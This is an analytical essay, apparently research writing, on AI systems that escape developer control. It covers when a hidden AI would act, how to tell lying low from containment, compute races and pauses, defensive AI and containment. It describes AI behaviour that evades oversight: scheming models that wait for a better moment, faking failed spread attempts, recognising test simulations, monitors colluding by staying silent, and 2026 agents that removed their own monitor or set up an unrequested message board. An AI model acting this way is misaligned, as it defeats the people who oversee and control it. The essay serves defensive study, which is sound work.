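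In the timing rule, hiding lowers *h* but also slows the growth of *p*. A system that did nothing might be almost impossible to find, but its prospects would depend entirely on outside changes, such as people relying more on AI. A wait of several months or a few years is therefore much more plausible than a wait of decades.

### Systems that do not plan this way

The timing rule assumes that the system has a long-term aim and judges its chances correctly. *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. It contrasts a model that wants as many paperclips as possible across all time and space with one that wants three to five before 5 p.m. today and can almost certainly get them without taking over anything.

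A system with a short horizon has less reason to wait. If it discounts future success at a rate *d*, it should wait only while *p* grows faster than *h* + *d*. A system that valued success next month half as much as success now, with *h* still at 5%, would wait only if its chance of success more than doubled every month. A system whose only goal was its current task would have no reason to wait after that task ended. The 2026 agents seem to have been closer to this last type, since they were mostly pursuing tasks people had given them.

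Such a system's behaviour would be hard to predict from the timing rule, but it might be easier to influence, because changing the instructions could be enough.

Systems with modest aims may prefer a different strategy. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* argues that an AI with unusual values could promote them through writing, videos and social media instead of risking everything for a small chance of total control. If the value of influence were proportional to its amount, a guaranteed 2% of total influence would be worth twice as much as a 1% chance of all of it. An AI that chose this strategy would act early and in public, so it would be easier to notice than one in hiding.

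Redwood Research suggests offering weak misaligned systems a deal, such as a donation to a foundation that serves their interests, in return for revealing their misalignment and helping people make later systems safe. The proposal is for AI inside a company, but people could make a similar offer to an escaped system whose aims are easy to satisfy. Trust would be a serious problem, because the system could not be sure that people would keep their promise, and people could not be sure that it had surrendered every copy.

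Finally, a system may misjudge its chances of success and act much too early. If 20 systems escaped independently and each had a 5% chance of doing this, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. The first attempt would then probably come from one of the most reckless systems, so defeating it would be weak evidence that people could defeat the others.

### Telling a hidden system from a contained one

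An escaped AI population that stays at the same small size for months may be contained, meaning it tries to spread and fails, or hidden, meaning it could spread but chooses not to. The two may look the same from outside. A contained population may be stable because something reduces it whenever it grows. If a hidden population is waiting for a better moment, its stability is temporary and could end when it decides to act.

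The more likely a hidden system would be to cause a visible incident, the more strongly a period without one suggests that an escaped system is contained. Suppose people initially think an escaped system is equally likely to be hidden or contained, and assume that a contained one would cause no visible incidents.

| Chance that a hidden system reveals itself in a month | Probability that it is hidden after six quiet months |
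|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 0% | 50% |

Six months without any sign of an escaped AI would almost rule out a clumsy system but would be little or no evidence against a patient one. The absence of signs is also weaker evidence if nobody is looking for them. Anthropic took about three months to notice the first of its 2026 incidents, even though its models were not lying low.

Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, warned of a similar mistake in international politics. Governments save their best means of surprise for important events, so their opponents may become overconfident in their predictions just when the stakes are high. He also argued that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise and deception. With AI, this could happen if people come to trust a monitoring system that the AI has learned to avoid.

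Gruetzemacher writes that if governments disconnected networks to stop a rogue AI, the AI would probably stay hidden, and people would be strongly tempted to reconnect the networks even if dormant copies remained.

Some observations would help to tell the two cases apart.

| Observation | Contained system | Hidden system |
|---|---|---|
| Failed break-ins, payments and installations | Continue at a steady rate | Rare |
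| Money and passwords on seized machines | Mostly in use | Large unused reserves |
| An easy new target | Takes it | May ignore it |
| Removal of half its copies while suitable servers are free | Recovers slowly, if at all | May recover quickly, then stop at its old size |

If people know that an escaped AI still exists, complete silence is a worse sign than a steady series of failed attempts to spread. Regular failures show that something is stopping it. A clever system could fake them, but every fake attempt would risk exposing a real copy.

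Unused reserves are probably the most useful evidence that an escaped AI is lying low. Waiting makes sense for a planner only if its prospects improve. If they improve through its own efforts, it has to store money, passwords or computing power somewhere, and investigators may be able to trace the payments. They would find much less if the system were relying on people to lose interest or become more dependent on AI.

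Developers can also test the model, because they normally still have its weights after an escape. They could place new copies in simulated escapes and see whether they expand immediately, wait, or stop when their task is finished. The results would be uncertain, since some models recognize simulations and the escaped system may have changed its instructions. But if the copies expanded immediately in every test, the escaped system would be less likely to be lying low, and several months without signs of expansion would be more reassuring.

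## Whether an escaped AI keeps pace with the AI its rivals control

Developers will continue to build stronger AI after one of their systems escapes. If the escaped system improves more slowly than its opponents, it may survive but lose much of its power to do harm. Researchers argued about this in 2024, and much of their disagreement was about what the system would have to keep up with.

### The exchange over autonomous replication

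In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024) argued that researchers were neglecting AI that could copy itself and adapt without human help. He expected the number of copies to level off but thought such an AI might become like an endemic virus. He saw a 60% chance of a gradual, irreversible loss of control if the AI could adapt fully, which included hiding and resisting shutdown.

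Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who then worked at OpenAI, took the opposite view. He replied that escaped agents would live on the fringes of society and constantly fight off attempts to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading developers, with far less compute. If they grew large enough to spend large sums of money, they would have to fool the police as well. Ngo accepted that a superintelligence could do all this, but not that an AI of roughly human or slightly superhuman ability could. He was more concerned about the millions of possibly misaligned systems that companies would meanwhile deliberately put to work, some of them on AI research.

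Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that escaped agents would probably fall behind if developers kept going at full speed. But if misalignment turned out to be a serious danger, people might want to slow down, and then the agents could overtake them.

Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, thought that AI agents of about human level might be difficult to shut down fully even if the world made a concerted effort. They could work as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, and governments have rarely managed to eliminate insurgencies or hacker networks completely. But he did not expect the agents to get hold of 5% of the world's GPUs or to rival a well-funded company, and he did not think that survival alone would enable them to take over.

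Other commenters challenged Ngo's assumptions. One asked why agents good at hacking would not steal the developers' progress. Another put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AI at only about 60%. This commenter also knew of no law against an autonomous AI that otherwise behaved legally.

The argument that an escaped AI could keep pace by stealing better models is weaker than it looks, because the best models are among the best defended. An agent would already need to be highly capable to steal one.

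Ngo and Wijk disagree less than their tone suggests. Ngo mainly doubts that escaped agents would matter much, while Wijk doubts that people could get rid of them all. If both are right, some escaped agents would persist but have limited effect.

### Relative and absolute strength

A system's *absolute strength* is what it can do, and its *relative strength* is how that compares with what its opponents can do at the time. A system can gain one while losing the other.

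Suppose an escaped system starts with 1% of a developer's compute and doubles it every year, while the developer's compute grows fivefold. After *t* years the system's share is

1% × (2/5)^*t*,

which is 0.4% after one year and 0.16% after two. Yet the system now has four times as much compute as it started with. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, and the system can use the improvements, its *effective compute* (compute adjusted for efficiency) has grown by (2 × 3)², or 36-fold. The developer's has grown 225-fold.

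Fivefold annual growth is realistic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's total compute, for training and everything else, grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the escaped system's share would be 0.25% after two years.

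The system's own growth rate is an assumption, but not a very demanding one. AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so a system that bought its chips could double its yearly purchases of computing power by spending about a third more each year. To increase them fivefold, it would have to more than triple its spending every year. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is also an assumption. If the system got none of those efficiency improvements, its effective compute would grow only fourfold in two years, and its effective share would fall below 0.02%.

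Even 1% of a leading developer's computing power is a lot. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 1% would be 17,000 H100s. Renting that many would cost roughly $1.0 million to $1.6 million a day at the prices Air and colleagues give. Ngo had this kind of operation in mind when he compared large groups of agents to large-scale criminal organizations, which the authorities can detect in many ways. The 160 processors in the earlier example of a 10-trillion-parameter model are only about 0.01% of OpenAI's total.

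The difference between those two sizes matters a great deal for a system training its own successor. The table assumes that each processor performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, and it uses Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute.

| Model to match | Time with 160 H100s | Time with 17,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight, January 2026) | 2.9 years | 10 days |
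| Grok 4 (the largest known training run) | 248 years | 2.3 years |

These times leave out failed experiments and the work of preparing data. With 17,000 processors, a system could train a respectable model quite quickly, but by the time it finished a run the size of Grok 4's, the largest runs would be about 40 times bigger if the trend continued. With 160 processors, it could hardly train competitive models and would have to rely on models that others had made.

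One commenter in 2024 suggested that escaped agents might end up with more compute than the developers if they could hack most of the internet. By Zhou and Freeman's figures, two million hijacked TV boxes have the computing power of about 40 H100s, so matching OpenAI would take about 85 billion boxes. Home computers with good graphics cards are far more powerful than TV boxes, but most of the compute suited to frontier AI is in data centres. Their owners can earn a lot by renting out every processor, so they have a strong reason to notice when one goes missing.

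### Harms that require a lead and harms that do not

World domination depends on relative strength, since a system has to overcome everyone who might resist it. Breaking into a company that uses the latest AI to find and repair its own flaws also depends on relative strength. Ngo's argument is convincing for these two threats, where a system whose share drops from 1% to 0.16% becomes less dangerous even as its abilities grow.

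Other harms require only that the escaped system reach a certain level of capability. If a hospital runs old software with a well-known flaw, a better AI elsewhere protects it only if somebody uses that AI to fix the flaw. The same goes for swindling a person who can't reliably check a caller's identity. Computer worms may also belong here. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts worms that AI agents make adaptive with older worms, which people could stop by patching a few predetermined flaws.

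Finding flaws first also doesn't protect users until they receive the repair. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had already found and repaired those flaws, and the model used the published repairs to locate them.

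Suppose frontier AI becomes able to find a certain flaw today, an organization needs *T* months to patch it, and the escaped system's abilities trail the frontier by *L* months. The organization is then exposed for *T* − *L* months, or not at all if *T* is smaller than *L*. With a six-month lag, a company that patches within two months is safe, while a hospital that takes two years is exposed for 18 months. Shrinking the lag to four months would raise the hospital's exposure to 20 months, while patching in one year with the original lag would cut it to six. Slow organizations therefore benefit much more from faster patching than from a few extra months of lead. Even a fast organization can be exposed if the fix reveals the flaw, as with Firefox.

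Whether an escaped AI "becomes irrelevant" depends on which harm is being considered. Over two years, it could lose any realistic chance of taking over the world while gaining the ability to shut down a regional hospital network.

### Open-weight models as a floor

Ngo assumed that escaped agents would have to improve themselves. Segerie answered that the open-source community would do much of this work, since its members keep finding ways to make models smaller and easier to run. An escaped agent can download the newest open-weight model and use it for its reasoning. The lag between open and closed models therefore limits how far the agent can fall behind, as long as it has the hardware to run a good open model.

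Epoch AI found in May that that lag has averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on an index that combines many tests of ability. At its usual pace of about 14 points a year, the frontier would take nearly seven months to gain 8 points. Either the frontier moved unusually fast in that period or the four-month figure somewhat understates how far behind the open models are.

For hacking, the lag seems to be a little longer. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It also calls the risk from releasing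 a dangerous open-weight model irreversible.

The half-year lag describes how capable each agent is, while the 0.16% compute share limits how many agents the system can run or how large a model it can train. An escaped population that keeps switching to new open-weight models could have agents nearly as good as the developer's own, but hundreds of times fewer of them. Being outnumbered may not matter much for a break-in that a small team can carry out, but it matters a great deal for research, or for holding on to thousands of computers while people try to take them back.

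An escaped AI may also need only modest hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier AI within a year. That finding is more than a year old and concerns general performance. If it still holds and applies to hacking, an agent on a home computer in the second half of 2027 could have skills like those OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face in July 2026.

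When an escaped agent switches to a new model, it takes on that model's habits, a drawback these figures leave out. The escaped model could try to train the new one to share its aims, which takes far less compute than training a model from scratch, but it might do no better at this than its own developer did. It is therefore more plausible that escaped agents as a group could stay only a few months behind the frontier than that any particular misaligned model could.

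### What a pause would change

In September 2026, Amodei and others called for AI companies to slow down. This would change the example a great deal, but only if companies slowed enough. In the table, the escaped system again starts at 1% and doubles its compute every year.

| Yearly growth of the developer's compute | The system's share after two years |
|---|---|
| Fivefold | 0.16% |
| Threefold | 0.44% |
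| Twofold | 1% |
| None | 4% |

The system gains on the developer only if the developer's compute grows more slowly than the system's. A moderate slowdown in the developer's growth, from fivefold to threefold, would still leave the system falling behind. If the developer paused completely, the system would reach 4% of the developer's compute, 25 times the share it would otherwise have. Even then, it would need more than six and a half years to catch up by doubling alone.

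Better algorithms could shorten that time considerably. If the developer stopped improving its algorithms as well, while the system's algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the system's effective compute would reach 36% of the developer's after two years and overtake it after about two years and seven months. This is close to a worst case, because a system with 1% of one company's compute would have to match, alone and in hiding, the pace the whole industry set before the pause. It would also have fewer new algorithmic improvements to steal during the pause.

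Who takes part in a pause matters much more. If only the makers of closed models paused, open-weight developers would probably catch up with them within the year, and the escaped system could then run models as good as any in the world. If open-weight developers paused too, the system could still use every model they had already released, but it would have to make any further progress itself. A pause that leaves out open-weight developers therefore removes one of controlled AI's main advantages over escaped AI.

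Ngo answered the worry about a pause by arguing that a world able to stop AI development could also easily throttle escaped agents. Greenblatt thought this was probably true, at about 60%, but not certain enough to be comfortable. Companies need human employees, who are easier to trace than agents, so cutting off the agents completely might be considerably harder than slowing the companies. He guessed that having powerful AI at large might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. He also pointed out that an escape would be a sign that misalignment was a big problem. If so, people are most likely to want a pause when a system has already escaped.

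Ngo's answer is strong for a large system. To enforce a pause, governments would have to know where the big collections of AI chips are and what they are running, and their inspectors could hardly miss 17,000 processors. They could easily miss 160, or a few graphics cards in somebody's house, but systems of that size would struggle to do much research. The dangerous case is a system between these sizes, with enough compute to improve itself but not enough for inspectors to notice. The width of that range depends on how efficient AI research becomes, and it could grow during a long pause if the system found better algorithms.

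Whether an escaped AI keeps pace also depends heavily on what people pause. Developers that stop training new models can still run the ones they have, so they could use their existing compute against an escaped system. The players in the Washington exercise gave up that advantage by switching off all AI, so the system they were hunting no longer had rival AI to keep pace with.

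## Controlled AI systems as a check on an escaped one

People who still control other AI systems after an escape can use them against the escaped one in four ways. The controlled systems can look for security flaws so that people can repair them before the escaped system exploits them, watch networks for intruders, trace and delete the escaped system's copies, and occupy computers that the copies would otherwise use. In the epidemic models, all four lower the reproduction number, *R*. Repairs and competition for computers leave fewer machines for a copy to enter, while detection and deletion shorten the time it survives.

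Suppose that without defensive AI, each copy of an escaped system would make three new copies before being removed (*R* = 3). If defenders use AI to repair 40% of the vulnerable computers, *R* falls to 1.8 and the system still spreads. If they also use it to halve the time each copy survives, *R* falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. Controlled AI can therefore stop the spread even if it doesn't prevent every new copy. Whether it would do these jobs well enough is disputed.

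### Programs that hunt or crowd out an escaped AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines two AI tools that the United States could use on its own against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide and threatened catastrophe. One is *digital vermin*, an idea Vermeer adapted from his RAND colleague Edward Geist. The vermin would copy themselves onto computers the rogue AI could use and keep the processors busy with useless calculations. They would have to break into those computers and modify themselves to survive the AI's countermeasures. Ideally, people could switch them off after the crisis, but Vermeer warns that the AI might find the off switch and use it.

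The SIS model gives a rough idea of when vermin would work. Suppose a computer can host the vermin or the AI but not both, and neither can evict the other. Whichever has the higher *R* then eventually drives the other out. Vermin with an *R* of 2 occupy half of the vulnerable computers, so each copy of an AI with an *R* of 1.25 makes only 0.625 new copies, and the AI disappears. If the AI's *R* is 3, the vermin disappear instead.

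A small program has an advantage in this contest because it copies itself faster than a large model and runs on more machines. But it would need to fill the expensive servers that can run the model, and their owners would want to remove the program too. The kill switch might also fail. The Mozi botnet was still spreading about two years after someone sent it an update designed to shut it down.

Vermeer's other tool is a *hunter/killer AI*, which would search for the rogue AI on the computers it had reached and delete it. The hunter would need to be strong enough to beat an opponent that adapts, yet remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible, because the limits that keep a hunter under control could stop it from matching an opponent that has none. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, thinks the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained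 as the rogue AI. If so, each hunter could also escape.

A controlled AI hunting an escaped one could use entire data centres, while the escaped AI would have to compete for scattered machines. This advantage might make up for the controlled AI's limits. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other drastic measures he examined, but calls them highly speculative.

Gruetzemacher would use both tools mainly to eliminate a system that people had already contained, because neither immediately cuts off its computers, network or power. Even then, they could miss a system like one he imagines, which splits its weights among household devices and leaves a program to restart it when the news suggests that people are relaxing containment. Vermin cannot starve a copy that isn't running, and a hunter would have to recognize fragments of its weights.

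Many of these doubts concern a tool that has to break into computers worldwide. In a localized loss of control, a company could run a hunter on its own network, and other owners could allow it onto theirs. This hunter would not need to break in or copy itself, so its operators could keep it under much tighter control, but it could not reach machines whose owners refused to cooperate.

### Why good AI might fail to defend against bad

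In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argued that well-behaved artificial general intelligence (AGI) would often fail to protect people from AGI that had escaped control. AGI is roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as a person. Byrnes thought that attack may be easier than defence, that a well-behaved AGI may lack resources, and that people may not trust it enough to let it act freely. He also thought responsible people may be reluctant to use their AGI aggressively.

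The usual argument that attack is easier is that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. If an organization has 100 possible entry points and closes each with 99% reliability, there is a 63% chance that at least one stays open. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* gives the example of an AI guarding a house, which can't just wait for attacks because another AI could cut off the power. To be safe, the guarding AI would have to control far more of the world than the house.

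An intruder has to avoid detection at every step. If a break-in takes ten steps and the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each one, only about 35% of break-ins go unnoticed. An escaped AI that needs somewhere to run has to stay unnoticed long after it gets in, so the defender has more time to detect it than to detect an attacker who only wants to cut off the power.

otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, propose a "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in one domain, such as biological weapons, and that is enough for a takeover, success in every other domain is useless to the defenders. They rate biology as strongly favourable to attackers and cybersecurity as moderately so, but call these ratings speculative. Their theorem is true almost by definition, and it is about takeover. To keep an escaped AI from spreading, defenders do not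 have to be unbeatable in every domain, and several imperfect defences can add up.

Legal limits are a more serious problem. As otto.barten and Martin point out, an escaped AI can hack servers and spend stolen money, while a defending AI has to obey the law because its owners are liable for what it does. A security company may have few legal options outside its clients' servers. Police can act only in their own territory and after somebody has broken the law, and an army or secret service operating abroad could lead to war.

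The law also gives defenders money, staff and the cooperation of the authorities. If an AI has hijacked a server, the server's owner would normally want the AI removed. A company that unknowingly rents servers to the AI may need more persuasion, because it would lose a paying customer. The law is therefore a smaller obstacle to removing an escaped AI than to stopping one whose owner wants it to keep running.

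Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. He thought the only feasible solutions might be to forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, to rely on friendly AGI that would not let people correct it, or to build an enormous defence system after a catastrophe. He doubted that people would carry out any of these successfully. Relying on AGI that people cannot correct would be a strange response to a localized loss of control, because people would give up control of the defender as well.

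Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, is pessimistic even about AGIs that obey their owners. He argues that once many of them can improve themselves, whoever attacks first will probably win by hiding while their AGI rapidly becomes more capable. This depends on very fast progress in secret. A system with the 160 processors of the earlier example could hardly train a competitive model, so the argument applies better to future AI than to systems like those of 2026. In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's essay, Herd accepted that defensive AI could provide months to years of improved safety before superintelligence arrives, which may be long enough to deal with a localized escape.

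### The case for the defenders

The best argument for the defenders is that they would have far more compute. Under the AI researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", controlled AI that is aligned can copy any strategy a rogue AI uses, so the side with more resources should win. But a law-abiding defender can't copy theft or blackmail, so it needs part of its resource advantage to compensate.

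Developers can also let defenders use a new model first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find unknown flaws and write programs that exploit them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports. These companies supply software and computing to much of the world, so one repair can protect many users. Defenders lose this head start if the escaped system is itself the newest model, though its developer would still have the same weights and far more hardware to run them on.

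Some defences may work even against a much more intelligent attacker. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure from a superintelligence. Gruetzemacher describes RAND research based on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. The aim is to leave an AI only methods that carry a significant risk of failure or detection, such as persuading people.

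Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet and defenders have not got rid of them. In encryption, progress favoured defenders. Governments in the Second World War assembled teams of brilliant people to read each other's messages, but today anyone can download free software whose encryption probably no government can break. The overall balance may have held partly because attackers need defences too. An escaped AI would have to protect its own servers from the people hunting it, so a technology that made hacking easier would also help those people.

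But the balance between attackers and defenders may have stayed stable partly because people are cautious. They would have put far fewer valuable things online if they couldn't mostly defend them. The balance can also shift a long way temporarily, even if it returns to normal over decades. The Slammer worm reached most vulnerable computers within 10 minutes, although it was easy to remove afterwards. History therefore gives more reason to expect that people would eventually regain the advantage over an escaped AI than that they would stop it before it spread.

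### Blocked requests at Hugging Face

The July attack was an early test of controlled AI against agents that nobody had told to attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of these alerts revealed the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyse the attack log. They worked out the order of events, identified which credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

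Hugging Face first sent the data to leading commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company wrote that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". According to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), it tried a model from an unnamed leading American developer. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

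Developers have a reason for such filters. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* notes that hackers in recent attacks tricked AI models into treating the work as legitimate defense. But Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told CNA that defenders are at a disadvantage if such rules restrict them while attackers can still use capable models.

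The case supports Byrnes's concern about limits that only defenders obey, but it also shows that people can remove some of those limits. By 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face cut off the agents, OpenAI had given the company access through a programme for trusted users. The filters obstructed analysis of the attack but not its detection, so they did less harm than they might have.

Defenders who have to rely on open-weight models in an emergency also lose their head start, because they may have nothing better than the system they are fighting. An escaped agent can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did, and in Zhou and Freeman's study GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model through a test network.

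Hugging Face advises organizations to prepare for an incident by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. This makes sense for a company with suitable servers, but most hospitals have none, and advance approval to use a commercial model would help them more. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, similarly thinks developers should control who gets these capabilities rather than refuse everyone.

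Two other weaknesses were unrelated to filters. The intruders moved through several groups of servers over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. AI that detects an intrusion does little good until somebody acts on the warning. The analysis also did not establish whose model the agents used, and a similar uncertainty divided the players in the exercise by Smith and colleagues.

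### Finding flaws faster than people repair them

Anthropic's early access for defenders was part of Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Finding flaws used to be the slowest part of the work, but Anthropic says the slowest part is now checking them, reporting them and getting them repaired.

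According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Anthropic had by the same date reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects and confirmed repairs for 97 of the flaws, or about 6%. These figures would not include repairs that partners made to their own products.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier finds the small number of repairs suspicious, rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details. The low number is less strange than he suggests, because the project was only weeks old and maintainers had to check each report before changing their software. But he is right that outsiders need the details to judge how serious the flaws are.

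At about 100 repairs a month, maintainers would need another 15 months to fix the flaws that Anthropic had already reported. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, so more than half of these flaws would still be open when an escaped agent could download a model able to find them. Maintainers may well speed up, since AI can help them check reports and write repairs. But users still have to install each repair, and attackers can use a published repair to locate the flaw it fixes, as the Firefox test showed.

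These results weaken the argument that defenders gain an advantage by using AI systems first. Early access gives them a list of things to fix, but how much that helps depends on how quickly people fix them.

### Defenders that resemble the escaped system

The defenders' AI may be a copy of the escaped model, or may come from a developer that uses similar data and training methods. This similarity helps defenders find the software flaws that the escaped model could exploit. A developer that still has the model's weights can run a copy on a closed network and see which flaws it finds in a particular program. Two copies of one model probably overlap more in the flaws they find than two human experts would, so the developer can repair the flaws that the escaped model is most likely to use.

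Similarity between AI systems is a disadvantage for detection. Suppose five AI monitors each miss 10% of intrusions. If their failures are independent, all five miss the same intrusion only once in 100,000 cases. But if they share a blind spot, so that for half of all intrusions they either all catch the intrusion or all miss it, then all five miss about 5% of intrusions. Adding more copies of the same monitor cannot reduce that figure.

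A monitor might also notice an escaped system and deliberately stay silent. This would be a form of *collusion*, in which AI systems cooperate against the people who are supposed to control them. Thiessen reports that when people hope competing AIs will keep them safe, Yudkowsky often predicts that the AIs will coordinate with each other but not with humans. Thiessen thinks this is probably true but not very persuasive.

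Collusion is most likely if the defender and the escaped system aim for the same outcome in the world, because the defender then gains by letting the other go. Sharing weights is not enough to make them collude, because if each copy aims only for a high score on its own task, a copy tasked with catching intruders scores higher by reporting the other. The kind of aim that training produces therefore matters more than whether the two systems are the same model.

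The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence that AI systems could collude. OpenAI's agents used a package store as a message board without being asked to, and in October an agent removed its own monitor. But the agents on the message board were working on the same test and shared an interest in solving it. No defending AI knowingly protected an escaped one in any of these incidents.

To make collusion harder, otto.barten and Martin suggest cutting off or guarding communication between AI systems, or finding ways to build AI that cannot collude. A monitor doesn't need a way to reply to the system it watches, but it does have to read that system's commands and files, which could contain messages. Developers could also use monitors from another company, or the weaker but trusted models that Redwood Research describes. A weaker monitor would miss more, and one from another company might still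 share some blind spots.

Developers could test for collusion by having a model search a simulation for a copy of itself and then for a different model. If it reported its copy less often, they would have a reason not to use the model for this work. Equal reporting rates would be weaker evidence, because the model might have recognized the simulation.

### Conditions for stopping the spread

Controlled AI is most likely to work as a check if the escaped system is no more capable than the defenders' AI and people have arranged their response in advance. Even a capable defending AI may fail if it has to wait for permission to act. Suppose each copy of the escaped system makes a new one every two days. A defending AI finds each copy within 12 hours but needs another two and a half days to get the owner's permission to delete it. Each copy then survives for three days, so *R* is 1.5 and the system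 spreads. If the owner had given permission beforehand, *R* would be 0.25, too low for the system to keep spreading.

Cloud companies could include such permission in their contracts. They would have to limit what the AI may do, since it could otherwise delete a customer's work over a false alarm. Suspending a suspicious program and saving a copy for people to inspect would stop it almost as quickly as deleting it, and would be much easier to undo. This would also reduce the trust problem Byrnes describes, because owners who can reverse a mistake have less reason to insist on approving every action.

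The defences also have to cover most places where the system could run. If companies without them have enough suitable servers to keep *R* above 1 among themselves, the system will persist there, as it would in countries with many poorly maintained servers. Uneven defence by controlled AI is therefore one way a loss of control could last but stay local.

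## Cold War containment as a model for living with a rogue AI

People may decide not to remove an escaped AI if it holds something they can't retake without terrible damage. It might control a firm's data centres and their power supply, or a country whose government and army depend on it. Its opponents would know where it was, so their position would resemble that of a country with a hostile neighbour. The United States was in a similar position after 1945, when it adopted a policy of containing the Soviet Union.

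### Kennan's argument

The American diplomat George Kennan developed the idea of containment in two texts. In *George F. Kennan's "long telegram", 1946* (Kennan, 1946), a cable from Moscow, he told the State Department that Soviet leaders did not believe in permanent coexistence with the United States, but that the US government could deal with them without a general war. In *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (Kennan, 1947), he called for "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment" of Soviet expansion.

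Kennan wanted the United States to resist wherever the Soviet Union tried to expand. He expected this to work because Soviet leaders, unlike Napoleon or Hitler, had no timetable. They believed capitalism would eventually collapse, so they could retreat from superior force and try again somewhere else. A country that had enough force and was clearly ready to use it would rarely have to. Kennan also warned against threats that would leave Soviet leaders no way to back down without losing prestige.

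Meanwhile, Kennan thought, the Soviet system might weaken from within. Its people were exhausted, its economy was uneven, and it had no proven way to transfer power. The struggle after Lenin's death had shaken the state for more than a decade, and Stalin would also die someday. Kennan asked what would happen if the West held out for 10 to 15 years, and predicted either a breakup or a "gradual mellowing" of Soviet power. The Soviet Union did not break up until 1991, 44 years after his article.

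According to Milestone Documents' *George F. Kennan*, Kennan intended containment to be mainly political and economic pressure, applied where it would do the most good, and regretted not stating its geographical limits. In practice, containment became largely military. It relied on *deterrence*, threatening a response so damaging that the opponent prefers not to attack.

Western governments also restricted the Soviet Union's access to technology. From 1949 to 1994, they used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on lists of weapons and advanced goods to keep from communist countries. The controls did not stop every sale. In the early 1980s, for example, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers.

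### A border that a file can cross

An AI that controls a data centre has a border of sorts, made up of the walls, the network cables and everyone who goes in or out. This border is much shorter than the Soviet frontier, but a small breach matters more, because a copy of the model's weights needs only suitable hardware on the other side, whereas soldiers who cross a border still need supplies from home.

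Containment can work even if some copies escape. If escaped copies have a reproduction number below 1, each outbreak dies out and the number outside stays bounded, as in Cadotte's equation for repeated escapes. People would therefore have to guard the site and keep up defences everywhere else.

Guarding a whole country would be harder. Kennan's cable distinguished the Soviet Union's official policy from a "subterranean" one, carried out through foreign communist parties, unions and other organizations without admitting responsibility. An AI in charge of a country could similarly act through hired people and front companies abroad. Cutting off the country's networks would limit this but would also isolate the people living there.

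Both sides also need to agree on where the border is. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of *focal points*, conspicuous lines at which enemies can stop without negotiating. Examples include a coastline and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein argues that AI and people would have few such lines because an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory of its own. He suggests creating some, for example by giving AI systems a physical state in a place like Antarctica.

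This would give both sides an obvious place to stop, but also give the AI a secure base from which to grow. For an AI that already holds a data centre, "no copies outside this building" would be a simpler line, but a hidden copy is much harder to detect than an army that has crossed a river.

### Assets that people can threaten

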